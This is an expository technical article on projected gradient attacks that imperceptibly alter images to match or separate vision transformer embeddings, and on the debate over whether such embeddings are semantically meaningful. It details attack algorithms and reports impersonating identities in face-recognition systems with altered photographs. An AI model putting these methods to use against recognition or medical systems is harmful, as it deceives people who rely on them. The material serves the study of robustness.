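# Projected gradient attacks on vision transformer embeddings, and what they show about semantic meaning

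## Embeddings, image perturbations and the question of meaning

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, which other software uses in place of the image. Projected gradient attacks on embeddings change an image's pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, but move its embedding a long way, often to where an unrelated image's embedding lies.

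One such case involves fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. Doctors use them to grade diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina) by looking for lesions and changes in the blood vessels. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) imperceptibly altered a photograph of a healthy eye so that its embedding was close to that of a diseased eye. They concluded that the embeddings of vision transformers are not semantically meaningful. Whether that follows depends on what properties a meaningful embedding must have, and stating those precisely requires some formal definitions.

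### How a vision transformer makes an embedding

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to square patches of an image instead of words. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch contains 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each). A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length. The network adds a second learned vector to encode the patch's position, because the transformer would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

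The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the smallest of the original models. Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, mixes information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The new vector for position i is the weighted sum of all the values. Several of these operations, called "heads", run in parallel with different learned maps. The second part is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately.

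Every position draws on every other position in every layer, so the class token carries information from the whole image, and its final vector serves as the embedding. The alternative is to pool the final patch vectors, for instance by averaging them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two methods work about equally well when each has a suitable learning rate. MIL-VT, the main model in the eye study, produces both kinds of embedding. Taking the class token from the last layer is still common practice. *CanViT* (2026), for example, does so with 512 by 512 pixel images, which give 1,024 patches.

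An encoder is a function f from images to embeddings, and it compresses heavily. MIL-VT turns 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 numbers into 384, so some different images are bound to have identical or nearly identical embeddings. This is harmless, and even desirable, if the images differ only in irrelevant details, but it is a problem if they show different things.

Embeddings matter because many applications are built on them. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, explain that applications usually share a large encoder and each add a comparatively tiny component. That component may be a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers per class and picks the class with the highest sum. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained such a classifier on the class token of their 7-billion-parameter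 encoder without changing the encoder. It correctly labelled 88.4% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In medicine, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports training a component of about 2.1 million parameters on the same encoder's 4,096-number embeddings of chest X-rays. Image retrieval needs no further training, because the system ranks the images in a database by how similar their embeddings are to that of the query image. Language models that accept pictures typically take the patch vectors as input alongside the text. Some encoders, such as CLIP, put images and captions into one shared space, so software can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

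In all these cases, the later component receives only the encoder's output. If two images have exactly the same embedding, a classifier that works from that embedding must give them the same label, however it was trained. If the embeddings are only close, the labels will usually still match, but they will differ if a class boundary lies between the embeddings.

### Distance and similarity

The closeness of two embeddings is commonly measured in two ways. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

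Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank neighbours differently. For the two-dimensional embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), the distance from a to b is 5 and from a to c about 1.41, so c is nearer to a by distance. But b is nearer by cosine similarity, because it points in the same direction as a and so has a similarity of 1, while c has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96.

Many encoders avoid the conflict between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity by scaling every embedding to length 1. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) analyses methods that do this. With this scaling, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures always rank neighbours in the same order. If an encoder does not scale its embeddings this way, anyone who calls two of them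 "nearly identical" needs to say which measure they used.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err although it looks valid to a human. In the best-known example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon, with high confidence, once a faint pattern that looks like noise is added. An attack is targeted if it aims at a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

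The perturbation bound, ε (epsilon), keeps the change invisible by limiting how much any single pixel value can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.02 lets each value move by about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The bound is a rough proxy for whether people can tell the difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), but noted that fuller notions of perceptual similarity were still needed.

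Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search within the bound. Against a classifier it needs access to the classifier's internals, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. It runs like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the bound around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased.
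3. Move every pixel value by the same small step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

The new image is Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection. The method is called descent even though the loss goes up, because it descends on the negative of the loss. A targeted attack uses the loss for the wanted label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the bound is 0.02, the step size α is 0.008, and the gradient stays positive. The pixel's value goes to 0.508, then 0.516, then 0.524. That is above the limit of 0.520, so the projection sets it back to 0.520, where it stays until the gradient changes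 sign.

Such small changes can have a large effect partly because there are so many of them and they all move the output in the same direction. If a score depended linearly on MIL-VT's 442,368 input values, and raising any one of them by 1 moved the score by only 0.001, up or down, then changing every value by 0.02 in its most effective direction would shift the score by about 8.8. Changing every value by 0.02 in a random direction would shift it by about 0.013, because the contributions would mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but this simplified example shows why a network can be insensitive to random noise in an image and very sensitive to a chosen pattern of the same size.

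The search is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no method using only gradients would do much better. It is good evidence for the small networks they tried, but it doesn't rule out an isolated, far worse image that gradient methods would miss.

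An embedding attack uses the same kind of search with a different loss, one that measures distance between embeddings. The object that connects pixels to embeddings is the Jacobian. It is a table with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each pixel value, and each entry says how fast that embedding number changes as that pixel value changes. For MIL-VT the table would have 384 rows and 442,368 columns, some 170 million entries. Multiply it by a small change to the pixels and the result is approximately the change in the embedding:

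f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + J · Δx

The approximation holds near the image used to compute the table. Farther away, the table's entries change, which is one reason to take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each.

### What "semantically meaningful" may require

Shams and colleagues name two properties that a semantically meaningful embedding should have in clinical practice: stability, meaning that similar medical conditions should have similar embeddings, and distinctiveness, meaning that different conditions should have distinguishable embeddings. Neither is enough alone. For example, an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be perfectly stable but useless for distinguishing conditions.

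They also ask, as a separate requirement, that the embeddings organise images by clinically relevant features rather than by superficial resemblance. Suppose a hospital photographed all its diseased eyes with one camera and all its healthy eyes with another. An encoder could then separate the two groups clearly by the tint of the image, and on that hospital's photographs it would look both stable and distinctive without responding to any sign of disease.

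Even without that complication, the requirement that similar conditions have similar embeddings doesn't specify whether this should hold usually or always, or across which images. The other property has the same ambiguity, so each has at least two forms.

| | On average over natural images | For every image within the perturbation bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | Two photographs of the same condition, drawn at random, usually have embeddings close together. | However one changes a photograph within the bound, its embedding stays close to where it was. |
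| Distinctiveness | Two photographs of different conditions, drawn at random, usually have embeddings far enough apart to tell the conditions apart. | However one changes a photograph within the bound, its embedding stays distinguishable from those of photographs of other conditions. |

The average forms are close to what people who train encoders already measure. Wang and Isola define alignment as the expected distance between the embeddings of two images that should count as similar, in practice often random crops of one photograph. They also point out that if a class's embeddings cluster tightly enough on the unit sphere, a linear classifier can separate that class from the rest. High accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore evidence for distinctiveness on average, but it provides little evidence about images that turn up only when someone searches for them.

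*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) offers definitions for the worst-case forms that need no class labels. It assumes a bound small enough that the altered image means the same as the original. This assumption lets a claim about pixels become a claim about conditions. Some regions of an embedding space are more crowded than others, so the paper judges closeness by comparison with other images. Its measure of instability, the "breakaway risk", is the probability, for two images drawn at random, that the most harmful alteration of the first moves its embedding nearer to the second's embedding than to the first's original one. For distinctiveness, the paper uses the "overlap risk". Each of two images is altered to bring its embedding as near as possible to the other's, and the two overlap if the altered second image's embedding is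 nearer to the first image's original embedding than the altered first image's is. Both risks average over the choice of photographs and take the worst case only over the alterations, so a low risk is a weaker finding than the "every" in the table.

A single altered photograph can disprove both worst-case forms. The altered photograph of a healthy eye and its original are a divergent pair, because people cannot tell them apart but their embeddings are distant. The altered photograph and the one of a diseased eye are a near-identical pair, with different content and almost the same embedding. Neither pair shows whether the average forms hold, because an encoder may do well on nearly all the photographs that cameras produce and still fail on an image that an optimiser constructed.

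Shams and colleagues word their two properties in a way that fits either column, but their experiments search within a perturbation bound, so they test the right-hand one. Much of the dispute over what the altered images show arises because writers have different columns in mind and disagree about whether an encoder must satisfy both to be called "meaningful".

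## How projected gradient descent is used to match or separate embeddings

A projected gradient attack on an encoder needs access to the encoder's internals but no labels or classifier, because its loss compares embeddings. A matching attack moves the source image's embedding as close as it can to a target image's embedding. A separating attack has no target and moves the embedding as far as it can from its starting point.

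### The matching loss and its gradient

Shams and colleagues take half the squared Euclidean distance between the two embeddings as their loss:

L(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

Here x is the image being altered and t is the target image. Write e for the embedding error f(x) − f(t), which has one entry per embedding coordinate. The loss is then half the sum of the squared entries of e. If pixel value i rises slightly, entry k of the error changes at the rate J_ki, the number in row k and column i of the Jacobian. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate Σ_k J_ki · e_k. Collecting these rates for all pixel values gives the gradient:

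∇L = Jᵀe

Jᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns swapped. A pixel value gets a large gradient if it strongly affects embedding coordinates that are still far from the target's. Each descent step subtracts η times the gradient Jᵀe from the image, where η is the learning rate, or step size. To first order, this lowers the loss by η‖Jᵀe‖², so a small enough step always reduces the loss unless the gradient is zero.

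No software builds the whole Jacobian for this. Automatic differentiation runs backwards through the network once and returns the product Jᵀe directly.

The linear approximation also suggests why matching is possible. For MIL-VT, a match needs a pixel change Δx with J · Δx = −e, which is 384 equations in 442,368 unknowns. Such a system normally has infinitely many solutions, but at least one must stay within the perturbation bound at every pixel. The solutions differ by vectors in the null space of J, which are the pixel changes that do not change the embedding. The gradient has no component in the null space, because if J · v = 0, then v · (Jᵀe) = (J · v) · e = 0. A plain gradient step therefore uses none of the permitted change on pixels or patterns that have no effect.

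### Projected representation matching, line by line

Salman and colleagues used this loss and gradient in 2024 without projection, relying on the pixel changes to stay small without a constraint. The 2025 algorithm of Shams and colleagues, projected representation matching (PRM), adds an explicit bound. It takes a source image x₀, a target embedding, a learning rate η, a perturbation bound ε and a maximum number of iterations T.

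1. Set the working image x equal to the source image x₀.
2. Compute the loss between f(x) and the target embedding.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of x.
4. Replace x with x − η∇L.
5. Project: wherever x now differs from x₀ by more than ε, move it back to x₀ + ε or x₀ − ε, whichever is nearer.
6. Stop if x passes a convergence test, for example a distance to the target embedding below some threshold. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to T times in all.
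7. Return x.

The run returns its last image even if that image failed the test, so the embedding of a "matched image" may be nearly identical to the target's or may only have moved towards it.

PRM as printed departs from ordinary projected gradient descent in three ways. One is that it steps along the raw gradient, whereas the ordinary method uses only the gradient's signs. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to step in the steepest direction for whichever measure of size defines the bound. If the bound limits each pixel separately, the steepest step of a given size changes every pixel by the full amount, up or down, which is the sign step. If the bound limits the total Euclidean length of the change, the steepest direction is the gradient itself. PRM steps along the gradient but limits each pixel separately. It still goes downhill,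 but pixels with small gradients barely move and may never reach their limit.

PRM also has no random start. It begins at the source image, whereas the software library *Torchattacks* (2020), for example, first adds uniform random noise of up to ε to every pixel. Starting at the source image works for matching because the embedding error there is large, so the gradient normally isn't zero. But PRM follows only one path from that start, so a failed run is weak evidence that no match exists within the bound.

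Finally, the projection as printed, unlike the ordinary one, does not keep pixels within the valid range for an image. A black pixel with value 0 can end up at −0.02, which an ordinary image file cannot store. This could affect many pixels in fundus photographs, which have wide black borders, though an implementation can easily add the missing clipping step.

### A worked example with three numbers

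In a toy example, an "image" is three numbers (a, b, c), and an encoder turns it into the embedding (10a, 0.1b). The embedding is very sensitive to a, barely sensitive to b, and does not depend on c. The source image is (0, 0, 0), the target embedding is (1, 1), the learning rate is 0.005 and the bound is 0.2.

The gradient is 10(10a − 1) for a, 0.1(0.1b − 1) for b and 0 for c. At the source these are −10, −0.1 and 0, so the first step raises a by 0.05 and b by only 0.0005. At a = 0.05 the gradient for a has halved to −5, so the second step raises a by 0.025.

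| Step | a | b | Embedding | Distance to target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.414 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | (0.5, 0.00005) | 1.118 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.0010 | (0.75, 0.0001) | 1.031 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.0015 | (0.875, 0.00015) | 1.008 |
| 10 | 0.0999 | 0.0050 | (0.999, 0.0005) | 0.9995 |
| 405 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (1, 0.02) | 0.98 |

Coordinate a closes half of its remaining gap at every step and soon matches. Coordinate b rises slowly until step 405, when it reaches the bound and the projection holds it at 0.2. At that value it contributes only 0.02 of the 1 needed for a match. A full match would take b = 10, fifty times the bound. If the encoder multiplied b by 5 instead of 0.1, the same bound would be just enough. So a match exists within the bound only if the embedding is sensitive enough in every direction that has to change.

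Gradient descent never changes coordinate c, because the gradient with respect to c is zero. The c axis is this encoder's null space. Changing c from 0 to 500 by hand leaves the embedding exactly the same, however important c might be to a person looking at the image.

With sign steps of 0.005, a would need 20 steps to reach 0.1 and b only 40 to reach its bound. The drawback is that sign steps never shrink, so with steps of 0.03, a goes to 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12, then alternates between 0.09 and 0.12 forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary attacks on classifiers often cycle like this when they cannot find a misclassified image. With a fixed step size and no memory of earlier steps, a repeated image must lead to the same sequence again, so the paper's method stops the run at the first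 repeat and loses nothing. The cycles in that paper lay on the boundary of the allowed region, while the one here is in its interior.

### One run gives both kinds of pair

Suppose the source and target embeddings are a distance D apart, and a matching run ends at a distance r from the target embedding. By the triangle inequality, the matched image's embedding is at least D − r from the source's. If r is small and D is large, the run has produced both a pair with nearly identical embeddings, the matched image and the target, and a pair with divergent embeddings, the matched image and the source.

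Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, the earliest matching study discussed here, inferred that the altered image's embedding resembles the target's and is "hence far from that of the source". Shams and colleagues present the two results side by side, as if each added to the other. On one set of fundus photographs, for instance, their matched images had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with their targets and 0.34 with their sources, but both averages describe the same runs. A thousand successful runs give a thousand pairs of each kind but only a thousand observations, all of which rely on the assumption that people can't see the change.

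An embedding can move far from its source without matching a target. In the toy example, the final embedding (1, 0.02) is 1.0002 from the source's embedding but still 0.98 from the target's. Matching is harder because every coordinate must reach a specified value, while a large move needs only one sensitive direction. An encoder could therefore produce many divergent pairs and still resist matching, so divergent pairs are weaker evidence than matches.

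Near-identical pairs can also exist without divergent ones. In the toy example, two inputs that differ only in c have the same embedding, and finding them doesn't require the embedding to be sensitive to small changes. An encoder could have many such pairs even if no perturbation within the bound changed any image's embedding.

### Separating an embedding from its own starting point

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, describe a separating attack meant to disrupt whatever a later component does with the embedding, from labelling images to answering questions about them. Let z₀ be the original image's embedding, z the altered image's, and μ the average embedding over a set of training images. The attack lowers the cosine similarity

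L = cos(z − μ, z₀ − μ)

by projected gradient descent, with 50 steps of size 0.0004 and a bound of 8/255.

A separating attack that starts at the original image has a gradient of zero, a problem that a matching attack doesn't have. The two embeddings are identical at that point, so their cosine similarity is 1, its maximum, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at its maximum. In exact arithmetic, the attack would therefore never move. The same happens with Euclidean distance, because the error e is zero and so is Jᵀe. Pulfer and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, starts at the original image. Rounding errors can get such an attack moving, especially with sign steps, which turn even a tiny gradient into a full-size step, but a small random start is more reliable.

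In the toy example, suppose the attack maximises the squared distance from the source's embedding and starts at a = 0.001 instead of 0. With the same learning rate, each step now multiplies a by 1.5, and a reaches its bound at step 14. The embedding is then (2, 0), a distance of 2 from the source's, and b has had no effect.

Pulfer and colleagues subtract μ because many encoders produce embeddings that are not centred on the origin. Suppose every embedding has a first coordinate of 10, and images differ only in the second. Two quite different images might have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Nearly every pair of images would look similar, because the shared 10 is much larger than the differences in the second coordinate. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

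The paper reports that the average embedding is notably far from the origin in several encoders trained on images without labels, including versions of DINO and MSN. It calls centring necessary for cosine similarities to be meaningful, but centring made little difference to the attack's strength. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, a classifier's accuracy with DINO was 5.4% after attacks with centring and 5.6% after attacks without it. The corresponding figures were 0.2% and 0.4% for DINOv2, 9.9% and 10.4% for MSN, and 6.2% and 9.2% for MAE, which had the largest gap. Without any attack, accuracy was between 71% and 91% for all four encoders.

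Centring subtracts the same vector from every embedding. This doesn't change the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, so PRM's search would run identically with or without it. Their cosine similarity would change, however, so two studies that report cosine similarities can't be compared directly unless both use centred embeddings or neither does.

### The first matching attacks

Sabour and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in November 2015, about five years before the vision transformer. They worked with convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small learned filters across it. Their main example was Caffenet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and they usually took as the embedding the 4,096 numbers from FC7, one of its last layers. They posed matching as a constrained problem:

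minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² subject to |x_i − s_i| < δ for every pixel value i

where s is the source image. They solved it with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and keeps each variable within its limits throughout. Their usual δ was 10 out of 255, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Although the optimisation did not use labels, Caffenet gave the altered image the target's label in 95 of 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, and never gave it the source's label. Several other networks gave it the target's label in 97 to 100 pairs. In a larger test with over 20,000 pairs and a δ of only 5, 0.1% of runs failed to bring the distance to the target below 80% of its original value.

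The authors compared the neighbours of each altered image's embedding with those of its target. On Caffenet, the three training images nearest to the altered image, excluding the target itself, were exactly the target's own three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases, and at least two of the three matched in 95%. The authors also fitted a simple statistical model to the embeddings near each target. The altered image fitted this model about as well as natural photographs did, but images made only to cause a wrong label did not.

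Sabour and colleagues then tested whether such images result from training by repeating the attack on Caffenet with random weights instead of learned ones. With δ at 10, the attack on the trained network left an average of 12% of the original distance to the target at FC7. It also left 12% on a network with random orthonormal weights (weight vectors of length one, at right angles to each other), and 26% on one with ordinary random weights. With δ at 5, the figures were 32%, 34% and 52%, respectively. They concluded that the structure of the network may be one significant factor.

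This result also limits what a match can show about meaning. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cars or dogs. If matching works about as well on it as on a trained network, a successful match does not show whether an encoder has learned to sort ordinary photographs by class. The comparison covers one convolutional network, and an equivalent test on a vision transformer would be more relevant to the dispute over medical images.

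They also replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, solved the matching problem for that approximation, and measured how close the resulting image came to the target in the real network. The distance never fell below 80% of its original value, while the full method reduced it to 50% or less in all but the earliest layers they tried. On Caffenet, then, solving the linear equations once would not have been enough, and much of the reduction came from recomputing the gradient as the image changed. Salman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the linear model was a good local description of ImageBind, a vision transformer encoder, and that the embedding changed roughly linearly along the path from a source image to its matched version.

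The attack sometimes failed. With handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the authors sometimes had to relax the bound until traces of the target became visible. On a Caffenet fine-tuned on photographic styles, optimisation at FC7 often ended far from the target.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced the computationally heavy optimiser with simple gradient steps. LOTS stands for "layerwise origin-target synthesis", and its loss is the same half squared distance that PRM later used. Each step divides the gradient by its largest entry, so that the most affected pixel value changes by exactly one of the 255 levels and the others by less, then clips the image to valid values. LOTS keeps one copy with fractional pixel values for further steps and tests a rounded copy for success, so that the match still holds when the image is saved to a file.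 It sets no bound on the perturbation, but the change stays small because the run stops as soon as the match is good enough. A run that has not succeeded after 500 steps counts as a failure.

They tested LOTS on face recognition. These systems commonly store an average embedding for each person and accept a new photograph if its embedding is close enough to that average. They altered photographs of 12 people to imitate each of about 2,600 identities, with acceptance thresholds that would let in one impostor in a thousand by chance. Every attempt succeeded, whether the system used Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Against the full classification network, the attack failed on 41 to 45 identities per attacker.

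### Choices that affect the result

| Method | What the loss measures | Step | Limit on the change | When it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabour and colleagues | Distance to a target image's embedding | Set by the L-BFGS-B optimiser | δ per pixel, usually 10/255 | 500 iterations at most in the neighbour test |
| Rozsa and colleagues | Distance to any chosen vector | Gradient divided by its largest entry | Valid pixel values only | At a distance threshold, or after 500 steps |
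| Shams and colleagues | Distance to a target image's embedding | Gradient times η | ε per pixel | At a distance threshold, or after T steps |
| Pulfer and colleagues | Centred similarity to the original embedding | Gradient times α | 8/255 per pixel | After 50 steps |

Matching is easier in late layers than in early ones. In Sabour and colleagues' tests at a δ of 10, a run on Caffenet's second convolutional layer left 66% of the original distance, compared with 12% at FC7. For separating attacks on a small 12-layer DINOv2 encoder, Pulfer and colleagues found that targeting the middle layers worked least well, but they do not explain why. Attacking the class token in layer 6 reduced a classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 91.1%, while the same attack on layer 12 reduced it to 7.5%. Attacking the final patch vectors instead of the class token reduced accuracy to 0.1%, even though the class token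 moved less. The distance one vector moves therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the performance of later components will drop.

**Target.** At least one image is certain to produce a single photograph's embedding, because the photograph itself does. The average of many embeddings, which LOTS used for faces, may not match any image, but it represents a class or person better than one photograph with its own lighting and pose. The choice of targets also affects the match success rate. Sabour and colleagues mostly used targets that the network already labelled correctly. Shams and colleagues judged success by the target's true label, so if the classifier mislabels the target photograph, even a perfect match counts as a failure.

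**Step size.** With sign steps, the farthest a pixel can travel is the number of steps times the step size. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 40 steps of ε/40 from the original image, just enough to reach the bound. After a random start it doubled the step size, because a pixel that begins at one end of its range may need to cross to the other, a distance of 2ε. Raw gradient steps don't guarantee that a pixel can travel that far. In a linear encoder, the error in a direction with sensitivity s is multiplied by 1 − ηs² at each step, which in the toy example is 0.5 for a and 0.99995 for b. If ηs² exceeds 2, the error grows until the projection stops it, so a rate that is safe for the most sensitive direction is slow for all the others.

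Shams and colleagues nevertheless report that PRM works at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.9. It took about 8,000 iterations at 0.001 and about 1,500 at 0.09, while Salman and colleagues' version without projection took about 25,000 and 3,000. Raising the rate 90-fold therefore cut the iterations to about a fifth with projection and an eighth without it. In a linear encoder with small steps, it would cut them to about a ninetieth, so a linear model doesn't fully describe these runs. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of just three steps to make an undefended classifier mislabel an image, but they only had to push the image across some class boundary, while a match has to bring hundreds of embedding coordinates to particular values.

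LOTS stops as soon as a face recognition system would accept the altered photograph, so its matches are only as close as that system's threshold requires. A run with a stricter threshold or a fixed number of steps may reach a much closer match, or may run out of steps well short of one. Calling two embeddings a match therefore doesn't establish how close they are. Sabour and colleagues' ratio is more informative because it gives the remaining distance as a share of the initial distance between source and target.

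## The view that embeddings are not semantically meaningful

The case against embeddings comes mainly from one group at Florida State University, which made it in three papers in 2024 and took it to medical images in 2025. In the first paper, Salman and colleagues called the semantic meanings of transformer embeddings "fundamentally limited". By 2025, Shams and colleagues were writing that the embeddings of vision transformers "are not semantically meaningful". The wording hardened, but the argument stayed much the same:

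1. Software built on an encoder receives only the embedding, so it must treat two images with the same embedding alike.
2. Images with unrelated content can have nearly the same embedding.
3. Images that people cannot tell apart can have embeddings that are far apart.
4. Benchmark test sets contain too few of the possible images to reveal such pairs.
5. So high benchmark scores do not show that embeddings track what images depict, and the pairs in 2 and 3 show that they do not.

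The first premise is true by construction when the embeddings are exactly equal. The second and third are only claims that certain images exist, so finding some is enough to establish them. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a meaningful embedding must be stable and distinctive for every image within a perturbation bound, including images that only an optimiser would produce. Someone who requires these properties only on average can accept all four premises and reject the conclusion.

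### Null space and sensitive directions

The 2024 papers attribute the pairs to the encoder's geometry. Their main test case is ImageBind, a publicly available model that maps images, text and other kinds of data into one embedding space. Its image encoder is a CLIP vision transformer with 630 million parameters. The encoder turns 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers, so its Jacobian is a 1,024 × 150,528 matrix.

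A singular value decomposition breaks such a table into at most 1,024 independent parts. Each part pairs a pattern of pixel changes with a direction in the embedding space, and has a singular value s. A pixel change of length 1 along the pattern moves the embedding a distance s in the paired direction. The toy encoder (10a, 0.1b) from the previous section has two parts, one for a with a singular value of 10 and one for b with a singular value of 0.1. The remaining input, c, is the encoder's null space.

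ImageBind's null space is far larger. At least 149,504 of its 150,528 independent directions of pixel change, over 99%, leave the embedding unchanged to first order. The remaining directions, at most 1,024, make up what Salman and colleagues call the normal space. A few singular values there are much larger than the rest, so small changes along the corresponding directions move the embedding quickly. Salman and colleagues use the null space to explain how different images can share an embedding, and the normal space to explain how indistinguishable images can have distant embeddings.

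To measure this, they estimated how far the embedding moves per unit of pixel change along a given direction. Formally, for a direction v of length 1, they looked for the smallest L such that

‖f(x + βv) − f(x + αv)‖ ≤ L · |β − α|

for all small α and β. Along the patterns from the decomposition, the estimates agreed well with the singular values. They then sampled 10,000 random directions within the null space, where L was consistently small, and compared them with random directions in the whole pixel space and with the directions that the matching attack takes. Along the attack directions, L was about two orders of magnitude larger than along random directions and four orders larger than in the null space.

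Compression alone explains part of the hundredfold gap in sensitivity between attack and random directions. A random pattern spreads its length over all 150,528 directions, of which at most 1,024 affect the embedding. If all 1,024 singular values were equal, the encoder would still be about 12 times as sensitive to each of those directions as to a random one, because the square root of 150,528/1,024 is about 12. The remaining factor of about 8 must come from unequal singular values. In a linear encoder, a gap of 100 would arise if the encoder were as sensitive to about 15 directions as to the attack's and the rest had no effect. This fits the paper's remark that the Jacobian has "several dominating directions".

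A large null space is therefore not evidence that an embedding lacks semantic meaning, because an ideal encoder that ignored camera noise, shadows and background would also have one. Salman and colleagues agree that it is desirable for an embedding to ignore irrelevant differences, and object only when it ignores differences that matter. The size of the null space doesn't show which kind of difference the embedding ignores.

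Other researchers treat the same property as an asset. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, studied a null space that is exact and the same for every image. It arises in the first layer, where a linear map turns each patch into a vector. If a patch holds more numbers than the vector, the map must discard something. They computed how many dimensions it discards in several pretrained models:

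| Model | Patch size | Numbers per patch | Vector length | Null space dimensions per patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

The version of ViT-base with 32 by 32 pixel patches splits a 224 by 224 image into 49 patches, and its first layer alone discards 112,896 of the 150,528 directions in pixel space, or three quarters. Adding a pattern made only of discarded directions leaves an image's embedding unchanged, however strong the pattern is, so different images can share exactly the same embedding. But a photograph of a dog normally still shows a dog after such a pattern is added, so this method does not produce two images with unrelated content.

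ViT-large with 16-pixel patches loses no information in its first layer, so any null space it has must come from later, nonlinear layers. For those layers, Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find noise that barely affects the output whichever image it is added to. Shuffling the entries of a noise vector made it much more harmful, so the model tolerated the noise because of its direction, not just its small size. They then fine-tuned ViT-small on inputs containing such noise. The model came to tolerate larger noise, and its accuracy under a simple one-step gradient attack rose from 13.8% to 26.0%. Fine-tuning with random noise gave 23.2%, so most of that gain did not depend on the null space. The null space mattered more on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, where accuracy rose from 34.7% to 41.6%, against 35.1% with random noise. These results suggest that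 training an encoder to ignore more variation in its input can make it more reliable.

The Florida State argument rests on the matched images, because the null space of the Jacobian describes only the neighbourhood of one image, and the singular values at a matched image differ markedly from those at its original. No experiment in these papers turned a parachute into a fish by moving through the null space. The near-identical pairs come from the matching attack, and each pair includes at least one altered image.

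### What the first study shows by example

Salman and colleagues illustrate the attack mostly with photographs from ImageNet. They altered cat photographs so that ImageBind labelled them as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. They also altered photographs of a church, some golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry to have nearly the same embedding as one photograph of a boy holding a tench, a freshwater fish. In another example, they altered an image of random pixels to match a photograph's embedding. Further examples use images from MS-COCO and Google Open Images, two other large photograph collections.

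The paper includes similar examples for three other CLIP encoders (ViT-B-16, ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14) and five non-CLIP vision transformers (BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN). It therefore calls the method independent of model and dataset.

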